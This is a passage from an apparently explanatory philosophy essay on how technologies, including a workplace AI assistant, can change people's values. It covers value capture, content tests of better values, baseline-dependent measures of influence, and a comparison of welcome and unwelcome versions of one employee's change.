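It would be more informative if she did stop for a while. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. The study didn't measure values, but it shows that people may need a break from a system to find out how it has affected them.

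### Scores that replace richer values

People can also consent to a change, remain free to reverse it and still end up with worse values. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens "value capture" (*Value Capture*, 2024). By his definition, someone starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She then encounters a simplified version in her surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate her reasoning unaltered. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that being near a technology can be enough to cause value capture.

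Nguyen describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners to meet their daily step goals. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbit gave them a score for their steps, but they had no such score for friendship.

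Nguyen's better evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some were responding to employers, who also care about rankings, and Nguyen accepts that these applicants' values may not have changed. It is hard to tell from the discussions how many applicants were doing this.

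Nguyen objects that people who adopt a score as it stands stop adjusting their values to suit themselves. He doesn't object to getting values from other people. A friend may teach someone to love jazz, and years later that person will love it in their own way. He also doesn't object to using a score as a rough guide, if the person regularly checks whether it serves what they care about.

The argument relies on Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their values. They try a goal, notice whether living by it engages or bores them, and revise it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, did them with as much control as he could, and came home restored. A person who never revises their goal does not benefit from this feedback.

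A questionnaire may not detect that a value has been captured. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", people describe their values as they always have but use a metric to judge whether they are fulfilling them. An academic may still say she cares about truth but judge her articles by their citations. Likewise, the employee could rank benevolence as high as ever, even after coming to measure how much she helps by the number of requests she closes in a day.

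Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. A step count can get someone who has meant to exercise for years to start moving. The feedback he and Millgram rely on is also fallible. The man with the videos isn't bored, and someone who is learning to be more patient with a difficult parent may be miserable for months. Engagement shows that a value suits a person's temperament, but the value can still be bad for the people around him.

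### Whether the new values are better

Content tests compare the old and new values by a standard that doesn't depend on the person's approval or on how the change happened. Using them means assuming that some values, or some balances between values, really are better than others, and that people can know which. The food bank and the videos are easy to tell apart on such a test.

By Aristotle's standard, a virtue lies between too much and too little, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The right amount depends on the person, just as a trainer wouldn't give a beginner the same rations as the wrestler Milo. If the same is true of helping, a fall in benevolence could be an improvement in someone who can never refuse a request.

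LibreTexts describes a different standard, which compares people's satisfaction against their actual circumstances. Someone who is more satisfied than her circumstances warrant may have adapted to a bad situation. The standard would identify a contented employee whom nobody at work ever talks to, provided everyone agrees that this is bad for her.

Content tests work best for extreme cases such as cruelty or addiction. They are less useful for most changes among the ten values on Schwartz's circle, because reasonable people rank those values differently. For example, no obvious standard shows that an accountant should put benevolence above achievement. A content test used alone would also classify a change as growth if a cult had brainwashed someone into being kind.

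The most serious objection is that it is unclear who should set the standard. Aristotle leaves the right amount to the judgement of a person with practical wisdom, but it is hard to recognise such a person without already knowing roughly what the right amount is. An employer or AI company that sets the standard also has its own interests. For example, a firm that profits when requests are closed will easily persuade itself that its staff used to help each other too much.

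### The argument that no neutral baseline exists

Some writers doubt that it makes sense to fault a system for changing people's values. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures interaction is neutral. Every design makes some actions easier than others, and people come to want some of the things they learn to do. Even an app that chose its videos at random would leave people with new interests. Without the assistant, the employee's inbox, her targets and the colleague at the next desk would still have changed her values.

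The same problem affects attempts to limit influence. Kanwal and Tran propose to compare a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under a chosen baseline:

- gap at each step = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline
- total influence = the sum of all the gaps

The designers then set a limit on each gap and on the total. In the two-equation model, the gaps in the employee's value add up to 0.89 over her first five quarters with the assistant. A steady supply of trainees who made her care *more* about helping would produce the same total, because the gaps measure the size of a change but not its direction. The total also keeps growing while the change lasts, so a small permanent improvement would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

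The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the same office with no assistant, the gap eventually reaches 0.40. If it is an office where a human junior answers the same questions for her, her behaviour changes just as much and the model gives a gap of zero. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already on a harmful course, such as a person with an addiction.

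These arguments show that designers can't avoid influencing people and that any baseline involves a judgement, but not that all influences are equally acceptable. Suppose a colleague tells the employee over lunch that she helps people too much. She knows he is trying to change her mind, she can argue, and tomorrow she may have lunch with someone who disagrees with him. If her firm quietly makes forwarding the default on every computer, she may not know that anyone made a choice, and she may be unable to undo it.

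The firm's change also affects everyone at once. Colleagues' opinions will partly cancel each other out, but a default pushes a thousand employees in the same direction and leaves few people nearby who could show them an alternative. Ammann borrows a measure for this from Hardt and colleagues (2022), who define a company's "performative power" as its ability to cause change in a population through an algorithmic system.

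Influences can therefore differ in how open they are, how easily people can reverse them and how much power they give to one party. An influence can be open and still concentrate power. A state school system, for example, concentrates power over children's values and has effects that are hard to reverse, but many people accept it, partly because parents and voters can see the curriculum and contest it. There is no formula for weighing openness against power, but researchers can at least find out whether users know about a default, whether they can turn it off and how many people have the same one.

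### Two versions of the employee

Suppose the employee's benevolence score falls by 0.40 standard deviations over the year and her achievement score rises. In December she says she is happy with how things have turned out.

In the welcome version, she had been answering questions until eight most evenings because she couldn't say no. She decided to hand the routine ones to the assistant and told her colleagues she was doing so. Each month she reads some of its replies and decides whether to continue. She still sits down with anyone in real difficulty, and has found she enjoys redesigning the expenses form.

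In the unwelcome version, the firm turned on forwarding for everyone without announcing it and put a daily count of closed requests on each screen. She began to watch the count, and she now treats a colleague who wants to talk as a delay.

| Test | Welcome version | Unwelcome version |
|---|---|---|
| She approves in December | Passes | Passes |
| She still approves after learning how it happened | Passes, since she already knows | Uncertain |
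| She took an active part and could change course | Passes | Fails |
| She adjusted the new value to suit herself | Passes | Fails, because the count took over as it stood |
| The new balance of values is better | Passes if she used to help too much | Fails if colleagues in difficulty need her |

Simple approval doesn't separate the two versions, while the process tests separate them clearly. The tests come into conflict if one detail changes.

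Suppose the firm had also imposed the assistant in the welcome version, and she had drifted into the same healthier balance without noticing. The change would then fail the process test but pass the others. Trying to restore her old inability to say no would be odd, especially as that would be another change made without her involvement. It would be better to correct the process by telling her about the default and giving her a way to turn it off.

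Or suppose that in the unwelcome version she had installed the counter herself, understood what it might do to her and could remove it at any time. The change would probably pass Ammann's test, but it would still be value capture, and her colleagues would be no better off. They would have good reason to tell her she has become hard to talk to, but the firm would need a much stronger reason to remove the counter against her wishes.

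Her January self might object even to the welcome version. In January she believed that a good colleague never refuses a request, and by that standard she has become a worse one. If Aristotle is right that a person can help too much, her old standard was mistaken. Someone who disagreed with Aristotle could accept every fact about her year, including how freely she chose to change, and still think she had lost something.
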